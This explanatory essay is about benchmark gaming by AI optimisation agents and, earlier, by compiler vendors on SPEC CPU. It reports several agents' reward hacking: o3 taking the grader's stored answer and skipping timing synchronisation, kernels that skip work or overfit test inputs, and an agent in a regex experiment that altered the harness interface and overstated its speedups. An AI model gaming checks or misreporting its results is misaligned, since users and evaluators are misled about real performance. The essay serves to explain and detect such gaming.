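# How AI agents that optimise software can game performance benchmarks, and what it takes to trust the results

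## Performance benchmarks, agent loops and the ways a score can mislead

A performance benchmark measures how fast a piece of software runs. Programmers use benchmarks to compare compilers, databases, processors and libraries, and to check whether a change has made a program faster. AI agents, which are language models that can edit files, run programs and read the output, now do a good deal of performance tuning. They find real improvements, but they also find ways to raise the score without making the software faster for its users.

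In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, reports asking OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program that computes running totals on a graphics processor. The scoring program timed the run and compared o3's result with a correct answer it had already worked out. o3's code searched the scoring program's active functions for that answer and returned it. It also disabled the command that makes the clock wait for the graphics processor to finish. The result therefore matched, and the measured time fell almost to zero.

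### Suites, harnesses and speedups

A microbenchmark times one small operation in isolation, such as a matrix multiplication. A benchmark suite is a fixed collection of timed tasks whose results people usually combine into one score. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit body of vendors, universities and researchers, has published suites since the late 1980s. Its CPU 2026 product contains 52 benchmarks in four suites, most derived from real applications such as compilers, chess engines and flight simulators.

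The harness is the program that runs the code under test, times it and checks its output. Much of the recent work on AI agents concerns harnesses for GPU kernels, small programs that each run one computation on a graphics processor. In KernelBench, a suite of 250 kernel problems, a model receives working code in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and has to write a faster replacement. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compiles the submitted kernel and compares its output with PyTorch's on test inputs, allowing for small rounding differences. It then runs the kernel three times to warm up the processor and averages the times of ten more runs.

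A time in seconds is hard to interpret without another time to compare it with. The baseline is the existing implementation used for that comparison, and the speedup is the baseline time divided by the new time, so a speedup of 2x means half the time. SPEC uses the same ratio, with a reference machine as the baseline. That machine took 37,556 seconds to run one task, a program that plays Othello, so a system that finishes the task in 2,956 seconds scores 12.70.

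To turn many speedups into one number, suites usually take the geometric mean. If the speedups on n tasks are s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, the overall score is

G = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

In a geometric mean, doubling the speed of one task and halving the speed of another cancel out. If a new version runs one task four times as fast as before and another at a quarter of its previous speed, the speedups are 4 and 0.25, and G is 1. An ordinary average would give 2.125, which looks like a large improvement. SPEC's choice of reference machine also doesn't affect comparisons between two systems, because the reference times cancel when one system's G is divided by the other's.

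The formula gives every task the same weight. The programmer Dan Luu says in *The benchmarkpocalypse* (2026) that this is probably the wrong way to summarise a suite of text-searching tasks, because some of them surely matter more to users than others. One absurd result can also move the overall score. In a suite of 100 tasks where 99 speedups equal 1, a single false speedup of 374x (a figure that an AI-written kernel once appeared to achieve) lifts G to about 1.06, an apparent gain of 6 per cent with no real improvement.

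G also depends on which tasks it includes. Zhang and colleagues leave out any task that a model failed. When they made the correctness check ten times stricter on the simplest KernelBench problems, the mean speedup of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from 0.90x to 1.25x. It rose because the stricter check excluded problems on which the model's kernels were slow, not because the kernels had become faster.

### The agent loop

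An agent loop is a cycle in which an AI agent edits code, measures it, keeps or rejects the change, and repeats. In outline:

```
best = original code; best_time = measure(best)
repeat until the budget runs out:
    candidate = agent's edit of best, given earlier results
    if candidate gives the expected outputs on the test inputs:
        t = measure(candidate)
        if t < best_time: best = candidate; best_time = t
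```

Real systems add more parts to this loop. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides it into a prompt writer, a code generator, an evaluator, a store of past attempts and a selector that picks which attempts to build on. Systems vary a good deal in how they make that choice. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compares three strategies. Autoresearch works much like the loop outlined above, another strategy continues from the latest version whatever its score, and a tree search called AIDE can return to the most promising earlier version and branch from there.

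These loops can be cheap and effective. In one of Cheng and colleagues' case studies, 100 rounds took five hours, cost at most $15 and produced a method for spreading the work of a large language model across GPUs. The method balanced the load as well as a company's proprietary one and ran 13 times faster.

An agent loop keeps or rejects each change based only on whether it passes the output check and lowers the measured time, so a shortcut that does both is kept as easily as a better algorithm. This kind of selection can also happen without a loop. For example, Zhang and colleagues ask each model for five independent kernels per problem and report the fastest correct one.

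### Four ways to a better score without a real gain

With **falsified timing**, the code does the work, but the measured time leaves out some or all of it. GPUs make this easy because the main program hands work to the GPU and continues without waiting. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026), a benchmark for kernels written in the GPU language Triton, includes an example in which the submitted code launches its computation on a second stream (a separate queue of GPU work) and returns immediately. A timer that tracks only the usual stream stops before the GPU has finished.

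With **skipped work**, the timing is accurate but the computation never happens. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the original suite, lists kernels that do nothing. They pass because the harness reads the result from memory that still holds a correct answer from an earlier calculation. Work can also be skipped without any intent to cheat. SPEC warns about benchmarks that run a loop a billion times and print nothing. A compiler is allowed to delete a loop that has no effect on the output, and it will then seem a billion times faster than a compiler that kept it.

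Falsified timing and skipped work are both harness exploits, shortcuts that defeat either the timer or the output check. The running-totals program that o3 wrote did both.

Code that **overfits to the benchmark's inputs** is correct, but it is fast only on those inputs. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* (GSO team, 2025) gives an example from GSO, a benchmark in which models try to speed up real software repositories. The task was to speed up the exponential function in NumPy, a numerical library. A 16-bit number can take only 65,536 values, so GPT-5 computed the exponential of each one in advance and looked up the answers in a table. The human expert had made the underlying operation faster. GPT-5's version helps only callers who use 16-bit numbers with the default settings, as some of the tests did. All other calls still run the old code.

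Overfitting can be hard to distinguish from skipped work. GPT-5.5 wrote the 374x kernel for a problem that requires ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. KernelBench's test inputs all lay between 0 and 1. The kernel checked whether its input had the dimensions used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. This relies on the benchmark's inputs, as overfitting does, but it counts as skipped work because the kernel gives wrong answers when an array of that size contains a negative number. GPT-5's table, by contrast, always gives the right exponential.

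**Lucky measurement noise.** Two runs of the same program rarely take exactly the same time. Chips change their clock speed as they heat up, and data left in fast memory by one run can speed up the next. Suppose timings of unchanged code follow a bell curve around their true value, with a standard deviation of 2 per cent. If an agent tries 100 edits that make no difference and times each one once, the fastest timing will be, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the agent will report an improvement of roughly 5 per cent. The agent hasn't cheated, but most of the gain would vanish if the winning version were timed again.

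To guard against this, SPEC's rules require testers to run a whole suite either three times, taking the median result for each benchmark, or twice, taking the slower one. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a GPU benchmark from the chip maker NVIDIA, reduces the noise at its source by locking the GPU's clock speed and clearing its cache.

### The weak baseline

A speedup can also mislead when the new code is correct and the measurement is accurate. Speedup is a ratio, so both a slow baseline and fast new code raise it.

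KernelBench's standard comparison ran PyTorch in its default mode for 32-bit numbers. NVIDIA's recent chips have a faster mode, TF32, which slightly reduces the precision of matrix multiplications so that specialised circuits can carry them out. PyTorch users can switch it on with one line of code. On KernelBench's middle tier of problems, each of which chains several operations together, GPT-5.5's kernels had a mean speedup of 1.67x over the default. When Zhang and colleagues switched on TF32 for the baseline, the mean speedup fell to 0.88x, which means the kernels were slower on average than PyTorch with TF32.

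The cancellation that protects SPEC's comparisons doesn't help here, because the claim is about the baseline itself. Lin and colleagues distrust all software baselines because they keep changing. They instead measure how close a kernel comes to the hardware limit, the shortest time that the chip's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth would allow.

### The dispute over "reward hacking"

Much of this is usually called reward hacking, which in its broad sense means raising a measured score without the gain that the score should reflect. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark built to provoke such behaviour in coding agents, defines it as optimising a reward signal "at the expense of the designer's intent". Few would deny that o3's borrowed answer qualifies, but researchers disagree about whether overfitting does.

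Some use the term narrowly. METR applies it to models that exploit bugs in scoring code or subvert the task's set-up. Lin and colleagues use it for attempts to game the evaluator instead of producing faster kernels, which seems to exclude code that is truly fast on the inputs it was given. Luu treats overfitting and cheating as separate faults in a text-search engine that an agent built for him.

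Others count overfitting as a hack. The GSO team lists it among the hacks its detector looks for, along with tampering with the test environment and deleting features, and calls GPT-5's table of exponentials "classic reward gaming". By that standard, about 30 per cent of the attempted solutions were hacks, and 18 per cent were hacks that also passed the correctness tests. Zhao and colleagues go further and define reward hacking as the share of visible tests that a program passes minus the share it passes of held-out tests, which the agent never sees.

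ALE-Bench is a set of programming-contest problems with public and private test cases, and two studies use different terms for gains that appear only on the public ones. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), an earlier study by the SpecBench researchers, found that 46.8 per cent of optimisation attempts on ALE-Bench raised the public score without raising the private one, and it classed every such case as reward hacking. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, by Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), calls the same kind of divergence on this benchmark overfitting. On one problem, the system ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, while another system gained 1,606.

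The broad definition is practical because users whose software is no faster are equally badly off whatever the cause, and a gap between two scores is easier to measure than an agent's intentions. But software can fail held-out tests for ordinary reasons. Zhao and colleagues themselves found that deliberate exploits were rare; far more often, the agents had built features that worked individually but broke in combination. The researchers also measured a gap of 14.5 percentage points in a C compiler that Claude had written under human supervision without seeing SpecBench's tests. The compiler handled valid programs well but accepted many invalid ones because the tests used in its development had never included any, so it seems more accurate to call it incomplete than hacked.

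Specialised code raises a different objection, since it is sometimes what the user wants. One of GPT-5.5's kernels ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch partly because it assumed the data had at most 64 channels, the number in the test. Zhang and colleagues had two language models check the code for cheating, and both labelled this a hack. The researchers overruled them, arguing that hand-written kernels get their speed from knowing such sizes in advance.

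The headline figure depends on rulings like that one. The two judges read 453 kernels that had beaten the TF32 baseline and passed extra correctness tests. At least one judge flagged 48 of them (10.6 per cent), both flagged six (1.3 per cent), and the researchers upheld four (0.9 per cent).

Rates differ far more across studies. METR found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on a broad set of software tasks. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reports 73.8 per cent on KernelBench problems, where a kernel counted as a hack if it ran faster in isolation but failed to speed up the training of a whole model. That definition would include a sound kernel that saves too little time to show up in a full training run, which METR's would not.

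## SPEC CPU: how engineers gamed a benchmark suite by hand

Engineers were gaming performance benchmarks decades before AI agents could, and the best-documented cases involve SPEC CPU. SPEC released its first suite, which had ten programs, in October 1989, according to the online history *The SPEC Benchmarks*. For the current version, SPEC (2026) considered more than 70 applications and built 52 benchmarks from the 38 it chose. AMD, Arm, IBM, Intel and NVIDIA sit on the committee responsible for the suites, so companies that compete on the scores also help write the rules.

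SPEC distributes the benchmarks as source code. Testers are allowed to change very little of it, but they choose the machine and the compiler, the program that translates source code into processor instructions. A score therefore measures a chip and a compiler together, and a company can raise it without changing the hardware. Often that is a real improvement, since customers can use the better compiler too. But compiler writers can also study the benchmark programs for years and look for transformations that suit those particular programs.

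They had commercial reasons to do so, because server buyers use SPEC scores to compare machines and vendors quote them in advertising. In November 2001 Sun Microsystems, which made workstations and servers, issued a press release that used its SPEC scores to place a new processor "at the forefront" of the market (Electronicstalk, *SPARC shows higher performance at modest speeds*, 2001). Sun was under pressure from rivals at the time, and it promised that a chip with only a slightly higher clock speed would run benchmarks up to 72 per cent faster, according to eWEEK's *Suns 1GHz SPARC to Pack Punch* (2001).

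### matrix300: one line of code

The program matrix300, one of ten in the first suite, only multiplied matrices. *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a supplement to David Patterson and John Hennessy's textbook on computer design, reports that a single line accounted for 99 per cent of its running time. Speeding up that line would therefore speed up the whole benchmark.

The line was slow because the processor had to fetch the same numbers from main memory over and over. Multiplying two n × n matrices uses every number n times. Processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small and fast memory, but a 300 × 300 matrix of 8-byte numbers takes up 720,000 bytes, too much for a typical cache of the time.

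Compiler writers solved this with a technique called blocking. The compiler reorders the loops so that the program works on small square blocks, b numbers on a side, that fit in the cache. The program still does all the arithmetic, but the processor uses each number about b times per fetch, so traffic to main memory falls by roughly a factor of b.

In 1991 SPEC published results for an IBM Powerstation 550 with an ordinary compiler and with an enhanced one that used blocking. The enhanced compiler made matrix300 more than nine times as fast but had essentially no effect on eight of the other nine programs. The exception, nasa7, also consists of small numerical routines. The overall score is the geometric mean across the ten programs, so the ninefold gain on matrix300, which came from speeding up one line of code, multiplied the score by 9^(1/10), or about 1.25.

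Anyone could notice this from the scores without inspecting the compiler. The machine ran matrix300 about 730 times as fast as SPEC's reference computer, while it ran the other programs between 30 and 140 times as fast. SPEC dropped matrix300 from the suite in 1992.

Blocking is hard to call cheating, because it is a sound technique that numerical libraries use routinely and that helps with almost any large matrix multiplication. Much of the fault lay with matrix300, which SPEC had included to exercise the memory system but which hardly did so after blocking. However, IBM's results relied on special compiler settings that were used only for matrix300 and nasa7 and that an ordinary customer might never have found. The work also required specialist knowledge, and several companies developed or bought compiler technology for this one benchmark.

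### 179.art and 171.swim: Sun's compiler

SPEC's 2000 suite for floating-point arithmetic, SPECfp2000, had 14 programs. One of them, 179.art, uses a neural network to recognise objects in a thermal image. Luu cites Sun's twelvefold speedup of this program as a famous example of benchmark gaming. With 14 programs, the effect on the overall score is

G(new) / G(old) = 12^(1/14) ≈ 1.19

A customer who never ran anything like 179.art would therefore see a score 19 per cent higher and get nothing for it.

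SPEC's archive shows roughly when the change happened. The table compares SPEC's results for Sun workstations running at 750 MHz (*CFP2000 Result*, 2001), 900 MHz (*CFP2000 Result*, 2001) and 1.05 GHz (*CFP2000 Result*, 2002).

| Test date | Chip | Sun compiler | Time for 179.art | Overall base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2001 | 750 MHz | Forte 6 update 2 | 333 s | 326 |
| November 2001 | 900 MHz | Forte 7, early access | 31.8 s | 629 |
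| April 2002 | 1.05 GHz | Forte 7 | 26.8 s | 711 |

Between the first and last rows, 179.art became 12.4 times as fast, which fits Luu's figure. But the clock speed also rose by about 40 per cent, so the compiler accounts for only part of the gain. In *Sun breaks another SPEC benchmark* (2003), John McCalpin, a performance specialist at Sun's competitor IBM, attributed a 7.1x gain on the early 900 MHz machines to the optimisation itself, enough to raise the overall score by 15 per cent.

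Most of the jump from 326 to 629 came from the other 13 programs, which became about 1.7 times as fast on average over those five months, thanks to some mixture of the new chip, the new compiler and other changes to the machine. If 179.art had improved only as much as they did, the November score would have been about 552. The actual score was 14 per cent higher than that, a slightly bigger gain than Sun got from its next chip, which raised the score from 629 to 711.

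Neither Luu nor McCalpin explains what the compiler did to 179.art. Sun's June submission also includes a run with special settings, which cut the program's time from 333 to 138 seconds. One of these settings was named "-Amemopt", which suggests that the compiler was rearranging the program's data in memory. By November, 179.art ran in 31.8 seconds with the same settings as the suite's other C programs. These results can't show whether the optimisation helped software outside the suite, so the view that it was a benchmark trick rests mainly on how much more 179.art sped up than the other programs.

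That gap was easy to see in November, when 179.art ran about 82 times as fast as on the reference machine and the next-best program ran about 15 times as fast. USS Clueless' blog post *Stardate 20011124.1345* (2001) records that within days people were accusing Sun of "cooking" a benchmark. The blogger, who disliked Sun, also recalled an earlier episode in which a Sun Java compiler recognised one test in the CaffeineMark suite and reduced it to almost nothing. CaffeineMark's publisher rewrote the tests slightly so that the compiler no longer recognised them, and Sun's score fell back.

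SPEC did nothing comparable about 179.art. Sun's results remain in its database without a warning.

In March 2003 McCalpin noticed that Sun had added a compiler setting that made another program, 171.swim, 4.6 times as fast. This time he could work out that the compiler was probably using time-skewing, a technique he had helped to develop. 171.swim simulates shallow water on a square grid, updating every point from its neighbours' values at each time step. The original program reads and writes about 13 large arrays at every step and does only about three calculations for each number it moves, so the processor spends most of its time waiting for memory. Time-skewing advances one part of the grid by many steps while its data is still in the cache. Because each step needs neighbouring values from the step before, the region that the program can update shrinks by one point on every side at each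 step, and the compiler has to fill in the gaps later. Sun's description of the setting, listed in SPEC (2003), refers to tiling loops after "skewing" them, which is consistent with McCalpin's guess.

McCalpin accepted that the optimisation was valid but complained that it would be brittle. 171.swim spreads its update over three subroutines, treats the edges separately and builds its main loop out of jumps, and Sun's compiler had to recognise all of this. Another program could solve the same equations slightly differently and get no benefit, and its author would have almost no way to predict this. McCalpin calculated that the two optimisations together raised Sun's score by about 28 per cent, since (7.1 × 4.6)^(1/14) ≈ 1.28.

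Neither he nor Luu says how many engineers worked on these changes or for how long, though Luu says that skilled people spent a lot of time looking for such tricks. Agents have since sharply reduced the skilled labour this takes. McCalpin had been thinking about this class of optimisation since the mid-1990s, and he still called implementing it for 171.swim's particular source code "heroic (or masochistic?)". He couldn't decide whether to admire the dedication of Sun's compiler writers or their desperation.

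### The 2024 ruling on Intel's compiler

SPEC acted more firmly in February 2024, when it ruled that an Intel compiler contained an optimisation aimed at the benchmark program 523.xalancbmk_r. This program converts XML documents into other formats such as web pages, and a companion suite contains a version called 623.xalancbmk_s. SPEC attached a note to every result that had relied on the optimisation, including one that SPEC (2023) had published a year earlier. In the note, SPEC said that the compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to perform a transformation with "narrow applicability". SPEC left the old results in its database for reference but said that it would publish no more results that used the optimisation.

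The ruling affected more than 2,600 results, mostly from servers with Intel's fourth-generation Xeon processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*. The article also cites an estimate by the Linux news site Phoronix that the optimisation could raise a system's integer score by 9 per cent. Each integer suite has ten programs, so a gain of that size would mean that the compiler made this one program about 2.4 times as fast (1.09^10).

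SPEC's note doesn't describe the transformation, so outsiders can't judge how narrow it was, but they can see its effect. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compares a server that used the old compiler with one that had newer, faster Xeon chips and a compiler version without the optimisation. The newer server scored higher on nine of the ten programs but much lower on 523.xalancbmk_r. Its processor cores were nearly identical and ran at higher clock speeds, so it should have scored higher on all ten.

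ServeTheHome and Tom's Hardware don't explain how SPEC found the optimisation or report how much work it took to develop. Intel had removed it from the compiler before the notes appeared, so ServeTheHome suspected that SPEC and Intel had discussed the problem some time earlier. The optimisation seems to have required close study of the benchmark, since SPEC's finding covers both the program's code and its input data.

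### What vendors could say in their defence

A reader who commented on ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) suggested that an optimisation like Intel's could arise unintentionally, because compiler makers run the same test programs before every release and a compiler can gradually become tuned to them. That may explain some tuning, but it fits poorly with SPEC's finding that Intel's optimisation depended on prior knowledge of the benchmark.

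Blocking and time-skewing are easier to defend, because they are general techniques that give correct results. In one of McCalpin's experiments, time-skewing made a different SPEC program run about 30 times as fast when its data was too large for main memory. In the discussion of McCalpin's post, Greg Lindahl, who worked on fluid simulations, objected that scientists still used shallow-water models for places such as Chesapeake Bay, so faster code for them could have real users. McCalpin replied that those models have irregular coastlines and grids, and that almost any realistic detail of this kind would stop the compiler from applying the optimisation automatically.

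Programmers can write the shallow-water equations in many ways, and no compiler will recognise them all. McCalpin asked how many of them an implementation of the optimisation would have to cover before it stopped being a "benchmark special", the industry's term for an optimisation that serves only a benchmark.

### SPEC's rules

SPEC (2020) set general conditions for legitimate optimisations in its rules for the CPU 2017 suites. An optimisation had to produce correct code, and improve performance, for "a class of programs larger than" the suites. The vendor had to recommend it for such a class, document it and support it. Testers had to be able to argue believably in public that real applications could benefit, and they could not use compiler settings that named a benchmark's files, variables or subroutines. SPEC conceded that it was sometimes hard to distinguish a legitimate optimisation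 from a targeted one. It based the Intel ruling on these rules.

SPEC also requires every published result to include a "base" score, for which the tester must use a common set of compiler settings across the suite. Only for a separate "peak" score may the tester pick different settings for each program. The base score is meant to reflect what users get if they care about speed but won't tune each program by hand. This rule would keep the special settings that IBM used for matrix300 out of a base score. It wouldn't exclude an optimisation that the compiler applies under ordinary settings, which is how Sun achieved its 31.8 seconds on 179.art.

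For CPU 2026, SPEC replaced its general wording with an explicit ban on benchmark specials and criteria for identifying them. An optimisation counts as a special if it is triggered by a benchmark's name or other SPEC-specific information, if the compiler contains pieces of the benchmark's code or data, or if it depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark. It does not count as one if it speeds up at least one independently written, real-world piece of code by more than 1.75 per cent, based on the medians of ten runs with the optimisation and ten without. If an optimisation meets both criteria or neither, the committee uses its judgement. It may consider, for instance, whether the conditions that trigger the optimisation would ever occur in a real program, or whether an open-source compiler project has adopted it.

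Blocking would pass easily, because so much real software multiplies large matrices. Intel's optimisation would probably fail, because SPEC's description of it closely matches the ban on using information taken from the benchmark. Time-skewing for 171.swim is harder to judge, and would depend on whether Sun could find one independent program that its compiler recognised. An optimisation that made a benchmark 12 times as fast would pass even if it made only one other program faster, and by only 2 per cent, provided nobody could show that it had relied on information from the benchmark.

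Enforcement depends largely on competitors checking one another's work. SPEC's members review results before SPEC publishes them, and SPEC can investigate a result, demand a new test or remove a benchmark from a suite. But vendors may publish unreviewed results elsewhere, and SPEC employs no independent auditor, whereas the Transaction Processing Performance Council uses independent auditors for its database benchmarks. SPEC's rules rely on the tester's honesty. In the Intel case, more than 2,600 results had passed through this system before SPEC ruled against them.

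## The FRE regex engine: a month of unsupervised optimisation against a public suite

Sun's and Intel's compiler tricks came from specialists who had studied the benchmarks closely. In August 2026 Luu described an experiment in which an AI agent did comparable work with almost no human help. He had the agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, write a regex engine called FRE and spend a month making it faster on a public benchmark suite. He told it not to overfit to the suite but added no stronger safeguards, because he wanted to see what would happen.

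### How a regex engine searches text

A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that describes a set of strings, and a regex engine is a program that finds those strings in text. For example, the regex `\w+\s+Holmes\s+\w+` matches the name Holmes and the words before and after it. Programmers use regexes to search code, filter logs and check what users type into forms.

A typical engine turns the pattern into a state machine, then reads the text one character at a time. The machine's current state records how much of the pattern has matched so far. This method is reliable but fairly slow, so good engines avoid it when they can.

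Andrew Gallant's *Regex engine internals as a library* (2023) explains how he did this in the regex crate, the standard regex library for Rust. If every match of a pattern must begin with "foo", the library first looks for "foo", which is fast because processors have instructions that compare many bytes at once. It runs the full state machine only where it finds "foo". If a match must finish at the end of the text, the library can search backwards from there. If the pattern is just a fixed word, it doesn't build a state machine.

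Each shortcut helps only some patterns, so the engine also needs rules for choosing between them. An agent can therefore overfit by adding shortcuts and rules that suit the patterns in a particular suite, without making the engine less correct.

### What rebar measures

The suite in Luu's experiment was rebar, which Gallant also wrote. When he compared two versions of his library in 2023, he used 242 benchmarks for searching and 28 for the preparation step before a search. He believed rebar was the most comprehensive published regex benchmark.

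Each benchmark specifies a regex, a text to search and the result that the engine should return, according to rebar's *Benchmark Definition*. The document's example counts the matches of the regex "Holmes" in sherlock.txt, where the right answer is 137. Other benchmarks search a text line by line and count the matching lines, as the search tool grep does. If an engine returns the wrong number, rebar discards its timing. This check doesn't show how an engine arrived at a right answer.

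Luu summarised the results with a geometric mean, which Gallant calls "a very crude aggregate statistic". Rebar's own description calls the suite "a biased barometer" of the relative speed of some engines.

### From 1.4x faster to 10x slower

The agent took a couple of weeks to roughly match Gallant's Rust library on rebar. After another couple of weeks, it reported that FRE was 1.4 times as fast. Luu regarded Gallant's library as the fastest general-purpose regex engine, so he could have announced that he now had the world's fastest.

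He then looked for tests that the agent hadn't been optimising for. Rebar already included the first few regex benchmarks he found, and he didn't trust a language model to invent good ones. He settled on ripgrep's benchmarks, which were too big for rebar to include. Ripgrep is a file-searching tool that Gallant maintains, and *ripgrep is faster than {grep, ag, git grep, ucg, pt, sift}* recommends it partly for its speed.

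On these held-out tests, FRE was about 10 times slower than the Rust library. That figure understates the gap because it leaves out searches that took so long that Luu stopped waiting for them.

He attributed the unfinished searches to an algorithmic blow-up, in which the work grows much faster than the text. *yes, all longest regex matches in linear time is possible* explains one such case. The regex `.*a|b` matches either a stretch of text ending in "a" or a single "b". Suppose that the text is nothing but n copies of "b". At the first position the engine scans to the end looking for an "a", fails, and settles for one "b". It then moves forward one character and does the same again, so the total number of steps is

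n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2

For 10 million characters that is about 50 trillion steps, or 14 hours at a billion steps per second. A single pass through the text would take a hundredth of a second.

The Rust library slows down on that regex too. But a badly designed shortcut can cause the same problem with patterns that are otherwise quick to search for. Gallant gives the example of looking for a pattern's fixed ending and then scanning backwards to check the rest. If the ending is common but never part of a match, the engine may scan back to the start of the text every time it finds one. His library detects this and abandons the shortcut. An agent that judges a shortcut only by its rebar score could easily omit this check if nothing in rebar triggers the problem. Luu doesn't say which patterns caused the trouble in FRE.

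Overfitting may not explain all of the tenfold gap. Ripgrep uses the Rust regex library, and Gallant maintains both, so he has had years to make the library fast for this kind of search. FRE was a month old, and some of its weaknesses may have come from work that hadn't been done yet.

However, the name of one function or test in FRE's code, `formal_rebar_url_exact_fixture_uses_certified_execution`, suggests that the agent had written something specifically for rebar's URL benchmark, although a name can't show what the code does. Luu's follow-up post, *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore* (2026), includes the name in the results of a code search that his agent seems to have run during development.

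### Telling the agent about the held-out tests

Luu next told the agent that he was judging FRE on a held-out set of benchmarks and, according to the follow-up, that FRE was doing poorly on them. After the agent did more work, FRE was roughly four times as fast as before on those tests, but still about 2.4 times slower than the Rust library.

The 2.4x figure is an average over tests that a coding agent set up, and Luu thought some of them made little sense or deserved less weight. On the tests that seemed to him to matter, FRE was 4 times slower, though he says he knows "approximately zero" about how people use regexes in practice.

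Luu had also found in earlier projects that mentioning held-out tests worked better than telling a model to write general code or not to cheat. One plausible reason is that an agent told not to overfit still has only the visible score to work towards, while an agent told that someone will measure FRE on other inputs has to consider how each change would perform there.

The experiment can't confirm this, because it was a single run with no control group. Luu didn't have a second copy of the agent continue for the same time without the warning, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra work. Telling the agent that FRE was doing badly also gave it useful feedback. Ripgrep's benchmarks are public, so they may have been in the model's training data. Separating these explanations would take a controlled experiment with many runs for each instruction.

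Luu has shown elsewhere that a few runs can mislead. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (2026), he asked GPT-5.5 to optimise a piece of code, with and without a popular prompt that makes models write tersely. The prompt appeared to cut costs by 69 per cent after two runs of each version, but the saving was 26 per cent after 50 runs. The speedups had a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points between runs of the same model at the same setting.

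Variation on that scale couldn't reduce a tenfold deficit to a 2.4-fold one, although results may vary more in a month-long project than in a short task. FRE probably improved a great deal on the held-out tests, but it's unclear how much of the improvement the warning caused.

### The changed interface

Luu had written most of his post when he spent a minute checking the original claim, that FRE was 1.4 times faster than the Rust library, and found that it was wrong. He had told the agent to run the benchmarks exactly as rebar does, but the agent had changed the interface between the harness and the engine, which let FRE use extra optimisations. With rebar's interface restored, FRE was 1.5 times slower than the Rust library. The change had made FRE look about 2.1 times as fast as it was (1.4 × 1.5).

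FRE's lead had therefore depended on both a harness exploit and overfitting, and Luu called the result "doubly fake". FRE was still about twice as fast on rebar as RE2, a widely used engine whose design inspired the Rust library, though some of that may be due to overfitting.

The correction makes the warning about held-out tests look more effective. After the correction, FRE was 1.5 times slower than the Rust library on rebar and 2.4 times slower on the held-out tests, so it did only 1.6 times worse on tests the agent hadn't seen. If the changed interface inflated the earlier score by the same factor, FRE did nearly 7 times worse on those tests before the warning (10 ÷ 1.5). This is only an estimate, because Luu doesn't report a corrected rebar score from before the warning.

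He then let the agent continue, and the pattern repeated itself.

| Period of work | Agent's claim on rebar | After Luu's corrections |
|---|---|---|
| The original month | 1.4x faster than Rust | 1.5x slower |
| A few more hours | 1.28x faster | 1.4x slower |
| One more night | 1.5x faster | Not checked |

The middle row shows how much a claimed gain can shrink when it is checked. Going from 1.5 times slower to 1.28 times faster would make FRE about 92 per cent faster in a few hours. The corrected figures imply a gain of about 7 per cent, and since Luu rounded them, the true gain could be close to zero. The overnight claim implies that FRE's speed doubled again, but Luu had stopped checking by then, so there is little reason to believe it.

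Even the corrected figures are rough. Luu was trying to write the post in about half an hour, and he warned that its numbers had "a higher risk of being wrong than usual". He had found problems after a minute or two of looking, which suggested to him that there were more. The agent was also constantly changing FRE, so each measurement applies to a version that was soon replaced.

The mistakes Luu describes all made FRE look better than it was, and the hardware for the held-out comparison probably favoured it too. He used an ARM server chip with special instructions for processing many bytes at once, and the agent had written code for those instructions. He admits this was arguably unfair to the other engines. Undiscovered errors could have either raised or lowered FRE's results, but the main finding, that FRE's lead on rebar was false, doesn't depend on precise figures.

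### A search that didn't read the text

One problem in the second round involved a benchmark that counts matches of the regex `(?s)^(.*)$`. FRE returned the right count without reading the text.

It could do so because the answer doesn't depend on the text's contents. `^` stands for the start of the text and `$` for the end. A dot normally matches any character except a line break, but `(?s)` makes it match line breaks too, and the asterisk allows any number of characters. The parentheses only make the engine save what it matches. The regex therefore matches the whole text exactly once, even if the text is empty, so the count is always 1.

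The one exception is that in rebar's Unicode mode, a dot doesn't match bytes that aren't valid UTF-8, the standard text encoding. A damaged file could therefore produce no match, and an engine would have to read the file to find out. Rust's ordinary string type guarantees valid UTF-8, so an engine that receives its text in that form can safely skip the check.

This could reasonably be called a fair optimisation. It gives the right answer for every valid text, unlike the GPT-5.5 kernel that skipped ReLU, which would have failed on negative numbers. Gallant's library also skips work whenever it can prove that the result will be the same. If users did need to count the matches of this regex, they would be glad to get the answer immediately.

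But the benchmark exists to measure searching. Rebar's documentation describes searching the text as "the fundamental unit of work" in every benchmark except those that time the preparation step. According to the documentation, the expected counts give some assurance that the engines are doing roughly equivalent work. An engine that immediately returns 1 passes the check without searching the text. Hardly anyone needs to count the matches of a regex that always matches once, so the shortcut would save real users almost no time.

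It can still raise the overall score, as the false 374x kernel speedup could. A 10,000x gain on one of 242 benchmarks would add about 4 per cent to the geometric mean.

Luu counted the skipped scan as cheating, and he was right to remove it for the benchmark. The skip is harmless as a feature of the engine, especially if FRE has a general way to detect patterns that must match exactly once. It would look much worse if the agent had written code to recognise this one regex. Luu doesn't say which the agent did.

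Another problem from the same round is easier to judge. Rebar's grep benchmarks require an engine to search each line separately, which means starting thousands of searches. FRE broke this rule by searching many lines at once, which avoided most of that overhead. The technique is useful, and real search tools such as ripgrep use it, but the benchmark measures how well an engine handles many short searches, and the other engines had searched line by line as required.

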